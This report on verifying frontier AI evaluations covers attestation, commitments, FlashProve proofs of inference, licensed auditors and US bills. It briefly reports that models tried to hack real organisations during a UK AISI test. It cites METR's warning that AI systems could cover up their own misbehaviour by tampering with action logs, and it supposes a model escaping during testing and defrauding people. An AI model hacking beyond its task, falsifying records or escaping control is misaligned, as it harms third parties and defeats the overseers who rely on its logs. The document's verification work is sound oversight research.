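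The stolen key worked only for public models, so METR's practice of keeping sensitive credentials separate limited the damage. That separation partly failed in the second case. In May, while hackers were probing its systems, METR accidentally left open a way into a database of unpublished test results. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but somebody had added some data from models with restricted access. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had probed the same entry point, but METR saw no sign that they had found the flaw or taken anything.

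METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and paid for more outside testing. University groups that wanted the same access would need similar protection, which few could afford. Evaluators also have to contain the models they test. Cimpanu (2026) reported in *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* that two models tried to hack real organisations during a test by the UK's AISI.

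### Trusted hardware

An evaluator has less to guard if the secrets never leave the company. Some recent chips can run a program in a sealed-off area and give outsiders evidence of which program ran, a feature called remote attestation. The machine computes a fingerprint of each piece of software as it loads. The chip signs the fingerprints with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and an outsider compares them with the fingerprints of the program both sides agreed on.

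This can protect both sides' secrets. The developer supplies an encrypted model, the evaluator supplies encrypted questions, and both read the program that will combine them. They then learn only the final result, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains. For example, they might learn that the model failed three of 300 tests. As with FrontierMath, though, errors in private questions are hard to spot.

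Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation just moves the trust to the chip maker, and that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Nvidia also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats its H100 chips protect against, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. An ordinary customer may be able to accept that exclusion, but it is more serious in an audit, because the audited company or its cloud supplier has the chips in its own building. The UN board doubts that the protection would withstand every government, and suggests that rival states could build and guard neutral data centres together.

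The slowdown should be modest, because the chips do their usual calculations with some encryption added. Hardware that could convince hostile governments would cost much more. The most optimistic experts cited by the UN board estimate that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. Developers have published little about using attestation on frontier models at scale. In 2025 Anthropic and Pattern Labs described a system that releases keys only to machines with the right fingerprints, but they called it "just a sketch".

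### Commitments and random checks

A commitment ties a company to one version of a file without revealing the file. The company adds random characters to the file and runs it through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. It then publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the file, or find a different file with the same fingerprint. If the company later shows an auditor the file and the random characters, the auditor can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the file has not changed.

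A company can also reveal part of a log and keep the rest secret. It hashes each entry into a short fingerprint, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until only one is left. A log of a million entries takes about 20 rounds, so to show that an entry belongs to the log, the company reveals that entry and about 20 other fingerprints. The auditor learns nothing about what the other entries contain, and the process takes negligible computation. The largest use is probably certificate transparency, which keeps public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. METR suspects that its March attacker found the exposed server by searching logs like these.

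Suppose a company commits to a log in which 5% of the entries are false, and an auditor checks 60 at random. The chance that all 60 are true is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so the auditor finds at least one false entry about 95% of the time. This holds whether the log has ten thousand entries or ten million.

The auditor must choose the sample after the company has committed. A company that knew the sample in advance could make sure those 60 entries were true. If it could redo the draw in private, it would need only about 22 attempts on average to get a sample with no false entries.

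Rare falsehoods are much harder to catch. If 1% of the entries are false, 60 checks find one only 45% of the time, and the auditor needs about 300 checks to reach 95%. If only one of 10,000 entries is false, 60 checks will miss it 99.4% of the time, and that entry might hide a serious incident.

The auditor also has to recognise a false entry. If auditors notice only half of the false entries they read, the 95% chance in the first example falls to 78%. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined in its investigation at OpenAI were spoofed. A commitment to those transcripts would have preserved the fakes unchanged. In October METR warned that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, and recommended protecting the tools that record their actions as security-critical infrastructure.

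A sample can't include events that nobody logged. Sometimes the gap is innocent, as with Amazon's Bedrock service, through which businesses use AI models. It doesn't log requests by default, according to noze. Auditors can look for gaps by comparing the log with something the company can't easily edit. The UN board describes tamper-detecting meters that measure chips' power use and the traffic between them. If the logged work accounts for only 80% of the electricity, the company has to explain the rest. The meters would show that something was missing from the log, but not what.

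### FlashProve

A commitment fixes a model but doesn't show that the model produced a particular answer. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing the parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that they built it because users can't currently check whether a response came from the model they were promised, from a cheaper one that a routing service substituted, or from an attacker.

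Razzaq (2026) describes a two-stage process in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. The provider first commits to the model's parameters, which takes about 39 minutes. One commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. For each request, the provider then produces a proof that the committed model generated the answer. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

Proofs of this kind rely on random checks, much like the auditor's, but they first spread out any error so that a few checks will find it. In a simplified version, the provider turns the record of its calculations into a polynomial (a formula such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1) of degree below 1,000 and commits to its values at 4,000 points. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than 999 points, so the polynomial for a record with even one false step differs from the correct one at more than 3,000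 of the 4,000 points. Each random check therefore has less than a one-in-four chance of missing the error, and the chance that 60 checks all miss it is less than one in 10^36. Random numbers mixed into the record keep the checked values from revealing the parameters.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, and Pogorelec (2026) reports the results in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. One H100 chip proved about 110 tokens a second, which took 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model without a proof. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

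If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, proving a million tokens costs about $5. Proving ten million requests of 1,024 tokens a day would take about 1,100 of these chips, at $19 million a year. A service could instead prove a random sample of its answers. If it secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of them, an auditor who demanded proofs for 60 random answers would have a 95% chance of choosing at least one that the service couldn't prove. Those 60 proofs would take one chip about nine minutes and cost about 30 cents. FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has answered, so the auditor could choose which answers to check once the service had committed to them.

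FlashProve is still far from ready for most evaluations. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, while Epoch lets a model use up to a million tokens on one FrontierMath problem. Song also notes that FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, whereas commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. The two versions sometimes give different results, and then even an honest provider can't produce a proof, so an auditor couldn't treat one missing proof as evidence of cheating.

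Song has built an alternative that checks random samples of the calculations a service performs. Its default setting lets a provider skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. The method is also less proven at scale, since one of its main demonstrations took 450 seconds of chip time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

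FlashProve's users have to trust its software instead of the provider. The team proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The program that creates the proofs has no formal verification. Because a separate program checks the proofs, a bug there shouldn't get a false one accepted, but it might leak information about the parameters.

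According to Сизов, no laboratory, including Anthropic, plans to deploy FlashProve. Lagrange Labs may be the largest user of such proofs. It announced that its rival system, DeepProve, had generated more than 12 million AI proofs, but that is the vendor's own figure and doesn't show how large the models were. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) points out that developers have their own reason to want this technology, because it could reveal an insider tampering with their models.

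### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that a particular model answered 300 questions doesn't show that the questions were worth asking, or that the model would behave the same way outside a test. It also doesn't cover answers generated without a proof. Constantin notes that FlashProve could confirm that customers get the model the evaluators tested. But the company could run a more capable model internally without producing a proof. Constantin also mentions that regulators could check whether a provider's chips were serving approved models. To do that, regulators would need to know about all of the provider's chips, including any it rented abroad, and what each was doing.

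A proof about a model's parameters also leaves out its safeguards. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical parameters and differ only in their safeguards, such a proof can't show which of the two someone is using. The provider would also have to commit to its classifiers and hidden instructions, and prove that it had used them. Song's design already includes hidden instructions in the commitment.

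### Which conflicts remain, and who can pay

These methods work best when the secret is an input to a calculation. If a company can prove which model produced an answer without revealing the model's parameters, it can no longer refuse that check by arguing that the check would help rivals.

These proofs are much less useful when the result itself is secret. Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, and no proof could disclose those numbers while keeping them secret. The company could prove something less precise, for example that a growth rate calculated from committed benchmark scores was below two. But someone would still have to choose the benchmarks and the formula, and METR's own estimate depended heavily on its assumptions. Other questions, such as whether a company has overlooked a threat, can't be settled by calculation. People with access still have to judge those,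 which is one reason the highest assurance levels aren't yet achievable.

Small developers could afford the mathematical methods more easily than those that rely on human evaluators. Commitments are almost free. FlashProve is open-source and runs on one H100, although a company with a differently designed model would need skilled engineers to adapt it. A permanent team of visiting evaluators would cost millions.

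Developers of open-weight models need the least help, because anyone can compute the fingerprint of a released file. Their customers may still want to know whether a hosting company is running the released model. An auditor can check by running the same request on that model, which takes about as much computation as one ordinary answer instead of 70 or more. The auditor would need the full prompt and the random numbers that the host used to choose each word, so a customer should ask for both in the contract.

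## Licensed auditors, regulators and limits on their power

A proof can show which model produced an answer, but people still have to decide whether the model is safe enough to use. Proposals for making that decision differ on who writes the safety standard, who checks companies against it, who sees the evidence, who can stop a release, and who can appeal.

### Private auditors with a government licence

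Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who criticised the June shutdown, wants the government to license private auditors and leave most of the checking to them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. A developer that met an auditor's standard would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for wrongful harm) when a customer misused its model. The government could license any number of auditors, which would compete on cost, methods and technical standards.

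Auditors would review the whole company instead of approving models one at a time. Ball points out that developers already update their models almost weekly, and that future models may change continuously as they learn. Reviewing the company would also cover models it uses only internally, which matters if AI is speeding up its research.

Ball revised the plan in June 2026 in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, making legal protection one option among several for encouraging certification. The government could also buy only from certified companies, or require the largest developers to get certified. He expects that banks and insurers would avoid uncertified developers anyway. He prefers private auditors to a US government agency because they can pay experts more, buy computing power faster, and win acceptance abroad more easily. Ball disclosed ties to Fathom, which promotes this kind of auditor,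 and to OpenAI, his future employer and a company the auditors would check.

The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a private industry built from scratch. A team of six at each company, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, would take 30 people, about CAISI's entire staff. But a June draft bill described by LawAI would have given CAISI $100 million a year, enough to pay for 250 people at roughly $400,000 per employee, if the government could hire them.

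### Own rules, lenient auditors and less liability

Under Ball's plan, auditors would at first mostly check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, so a company could pass by promising very little. Ball accepts this criticism, but replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, that the leading developers are best placed to try, and that auditors who work inside several companies would soon learn which practices should become common rules. This is a reasonable start, but until those rules exist, a company with a vague framework has an easier audit than one that makes precise promises.

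Companies could also shop for lenient auditors, which would bias the results even if every auditor were honest. With three auditors to choose from, the average bias would be a little over half as large as with ten. The government could revoke a lenient auditor's licence, but only after noticing the leniency. Assigning auditors at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, would prevent this.

The liability protection might remove a useful deterrent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a customer will use a model to cause $10 billion of damage, and a $20 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents $50 million of expected damage, so a company liable for the damage should buy it. A company with legal protection lacks that financial incentive unless its auditor requires the safeguard.

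Liability does less to deter a company that couldn't pay for all the damage it might cause. A start-up with $100 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the safeguard would save it only $500,000 in expected damages. An audit might therefore do more good there than the threat of a lawsuit. But the start-up would have little reason to volunteer, because a full audit might cost $5 million and the legal protection would save it at most $1 million in expected damages. The same protection would save a company that could pay in full $100 million. A voluntary scheme would therefore attract the companies that lawsuits already deter and miss many of the others.

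Ball originally proposed fairly narrow protection from liability. He thought a developer should probably still be liable if its own model escaped during testing and defrauded people. He also notes that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85% in the US compensation programme for vaccine injuries. Lawmakers who adopt his idea could limit the damage by withdrawing protection from any company that misled its auditor or ignored the auditor's advice, and by requiring certified companies to pay into a compensation fund.

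### Who checks the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an overseer for AI auditors modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The board inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years, and it can fine them or ban them from auditing listed companies. Compulsory fees on listed companies provide most of its funding, so audit firms can't choose or pay their inspector.

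The board's inspectors found that the firm had gathered too little evidence to support its opinion in 34% of the audits they reviewed in 2021, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rate for the four largest US firms was lower, at 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. The inspectors often choose risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a company's accounts can be right even when the audit was poor. These rates are still high for a profession with detailed standards and a century of practice, both of which AI auditors lack.

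Some evidence suggests that inspections improve audits. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that let the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspect them with those in countries that didn't. Auditors who faced possible inspections were more likely to report weak financial controls or doubts about a client's survival.

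An overseer also needs protection from the firms it oversees. The accounting firm KPMG hired former staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that it had used this information to revise old audit work and that its staff had cheated on training exams. Frontier AI has far fewer specialists than accounting, so an AI overseer would find it even harder to hire people who have never worked for an auditor or developer and don't hope to.

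The board is also less open than its published figures suggest. If a firm fixes problems with its quality controls within a year, the law requires the board to keep its criticisms of those controls secret. This encourages firms to fix problems, but it leaves investors unaware of them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the agency.

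The FAA used to appoint such employees itself, and they reported to the agency. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to its managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the programme, and an FAA office with just over 40 staff supervised them.

A House committee's 2020 investigation found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the representatives who replied reported undue pressure. Late in development, Boeing also made MCAS about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials didn't know.

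There were some good arguments for delegation. US airlines had an excellent safety record in the decade before the crashes, and the FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The staffing argument is much weaker for frontier AI, where a few hundred government employees might be enough.

Licensed AI auditors would be more independent than Boeing's employees, because they would work for a separate firm. But a developer could still withhold a bad test result, or change a model after the audit without telling the auditor. Auditors therefore need a legal right to see the developer's records, a duty to report directly to the government, and prompt notice of changes to the model.

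### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version would have overridden state laws on the same subjects. Trahan has since revised the bill without him, and the new version would leave stronger state laws in place. Two other proposals would also leave them in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer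 could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Maloy is the only Republican formally behind any of the three current proposals.

| | FRONTIER (July text) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | Developers, subject to federal minimum requirements | The new regulator | The government |
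| Who checks? | Private auditors, licensed for the largest developers | Independent private auditors | Government evaluators |
| Who sees the evidence? | Auditors, and federal officials on request | Auditors, and probably the regulator | Government evaluators |
| Who can stop a release? | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | The regulator, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| Who can appeal? | The developer, at a hearing and then in court | Probably the developer, in court, as with most federal licences | The sponsors promise "due process" |

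The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) partly answers the objection about companies' own rules. It requires a "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, to have a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also have a licensed auditor judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate.

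A company must exceed both figures to count as large or very large, so a laboratory that spent $15 billion before selling anything would be neither. It would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents, but would not need an audit. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if a small company's models became dangerous.

Under the July text, a model's safeguards are adequate if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. An auditor who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% would calculate $10 billion of expected harm and pass the model, but one who put the chance at 10% would calculate $100 billion and fail it. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to settle the disagreement, so a company would gain a lot by choosing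 an auditor who estimates low probabilities.

The text would let developers choose their auditors but includes several safeguards against lenient audits. Licensed auditors would report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time. If a change to a model made an earlier finding wrong, they would have to say so within seven days. The regulator could order another assessment to check the first. An auditor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and the company hadn't fixed it. However, auditors might protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make their reports less useful.

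Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, praised the bill and called for verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", as quoted by Capitol Releases. But the July text makes licensed auditors immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone proves wilful misconduct. Few firms could get insurance for this work without that immunity, but it leaves losing a licence as the main penalty for a careless auditor, and that may come after the catastrophe.

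The July text limits secrecy more than California's law does. Companies could still redact the public version of an audit, but officials could read the full version, and the regulator would have 30 days to rule on a complaint that a redaction was too broad. Only federal officials and participating state attorneys general could complain, so a journalist or scientist would have to persuade one of them to do so.

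Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This is compatible with Ball's narrow protection, which covers customers' misuse. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of its research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Companies would also face civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a model but would not have the evaluators needed to judge whether it should.

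### The June shutdown under the FRONTIER Act

The July text has the most detailed limits on a blocking order. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary judgement that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem. The order would have to list the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would get a copy within three days. The developer could demand a hearing, where it would see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

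Anthropic had none of these guarantees in June. But under the July text, no court could review a provisional order unless someone argued that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. That exception might not cover a claim that a particular order suppressed lawful speech. A shutdown as short as June's 18-day restrictions on Fable 5 could therefore begin and end without a judge considering the evidence. The Secretary would have to publish final orders and the reasons for lifting any order, but not provisional orders. Only the developer would get a hearing, so its customers would still depend on it to contest the order.

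The bill would stop officials from using other laws to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would be a valuable protection, but an official might avoid it by giving a different reason. Lutnick's letter in June, for example, cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. Lawyers could argue for months over whether that was a claim about catastrophic risk.

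The bill's definition of catastrophic risk protects better against censorship, because officials could hardly use it against a model for criticising the president. The definition requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving a weapon, a cyberattack, serious criminal conduct or loss of control. It excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere.

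### Amodei's and Hassabis's plans

In his November outline, Dario Amodei calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Under his plan, the government could block dangerous training runs, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Blocking training would let officials act before a dangerous model exists. If they only blocked its release, someone could still steal or misuse the finished model. But outsiders can't see a training run, so the public would find it harder to tell whether officials had stopped a real danger or favoured a rival. The waiting period would set back the leading company most, since it has the strongest models to use. A follower could catch up in those months, but if every company had to wait, the leader might keep its advantage.

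Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's earlier draft bill, which leaked in October, was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The November outline partly answers his criticism by including a power to block training. The strength of that answer depends on how much evidence officials would need before blocking training, and the outline is too short to establish that.

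The standards body that Demis Hassabis has proposed could set common tests, so that companies couldn't pass by writing easy rules for themselves. On its own, it couldn't stop anyone from releasing a model, so it would be hard to use for censorship but would offer little protection against a reckless developer. If a law or large customers required its approval, it would have more power, and company experts on its committees would have more to gain from writing standards that their rivals couldn't meet.

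### Where the safeguards conflict

| Design | Opacity | Censorship | Market power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's licensed auditors | Auditors see the evidence, but the public may see only a certificate | Officials license auditors and don't approve models | Competition lowers audit prices, but legal protection is worth most to rich companies |
| Overseer of auditors | Inspectors re-check audits, partly in secret | Little direct effect | Inspections may drive out small audit firms |
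| FRONTIER (July text) | Officials can read full audits, and the public reads redacted ones | Narrow definition of risk, but up to 45 days without ordinary court review | Spares small companies most duties |
| MONITOR | An outside check comes before each release | Every release needs official consent | A company with one model earns nothing from it while waiting |
| SAFE AI | Officials see the evidence first-hand | The government writes the standard, tests models and can block them | Limits on growth could protect the leaders |
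| Amodei's outline | Evaluators work inside companies | Officials could stop a model before the public knew of it | A waiting period may help followers or preserve the leader's advantage |
| Hassabis's standards body | Common tests make results easier to compare | Little power unless others require its approval | Company experts could write rules that exclude rivals |

Licensing more auditors would prevent a few firms from becoming gatekeepers that could charge high prices or keep a new developer waiting. It would also make it easier for developers to find a lenient auditor and could expose their secrets to more organisations. Ball suggests separate bodies for cyber risks, biological risks and AI that improves itself, so three organisations might hold sensitive information about the same company. If each had a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would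 be about 6%.

Strict inspections can drive auditors out of the market. The accounting researchers Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These firms had tended to do worse work than the ones that stayed, so investors probably benefited. But AI has so few auditors that losing even two or three could leave developers with almost no choice of auditor.

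Strong rights of appeal protect a company from a politically motivated order but lengthen the time in which a dangerous model could do harm. The July text prioritises speed for the first 45 days and gives the courts more say afterwards. Congress could keep that speed by leaving the order in force while requiring a judge to review the evidence within a week. The judge could at least check whether any evidence existed, but would have little time to understand it.

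Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would do the testing, so companies could not choose their auditors. But an administration that wanted to punish a company would control the standard, the test and the penalty. Private auditors would make this harder, because officials would have to explain why they had overruled an outside report. The government could still stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors by assigning the auditors itself. An official could then send the strictest auditor to a company that had criticised the government, so a public lottery among qualified auditors would be safer.
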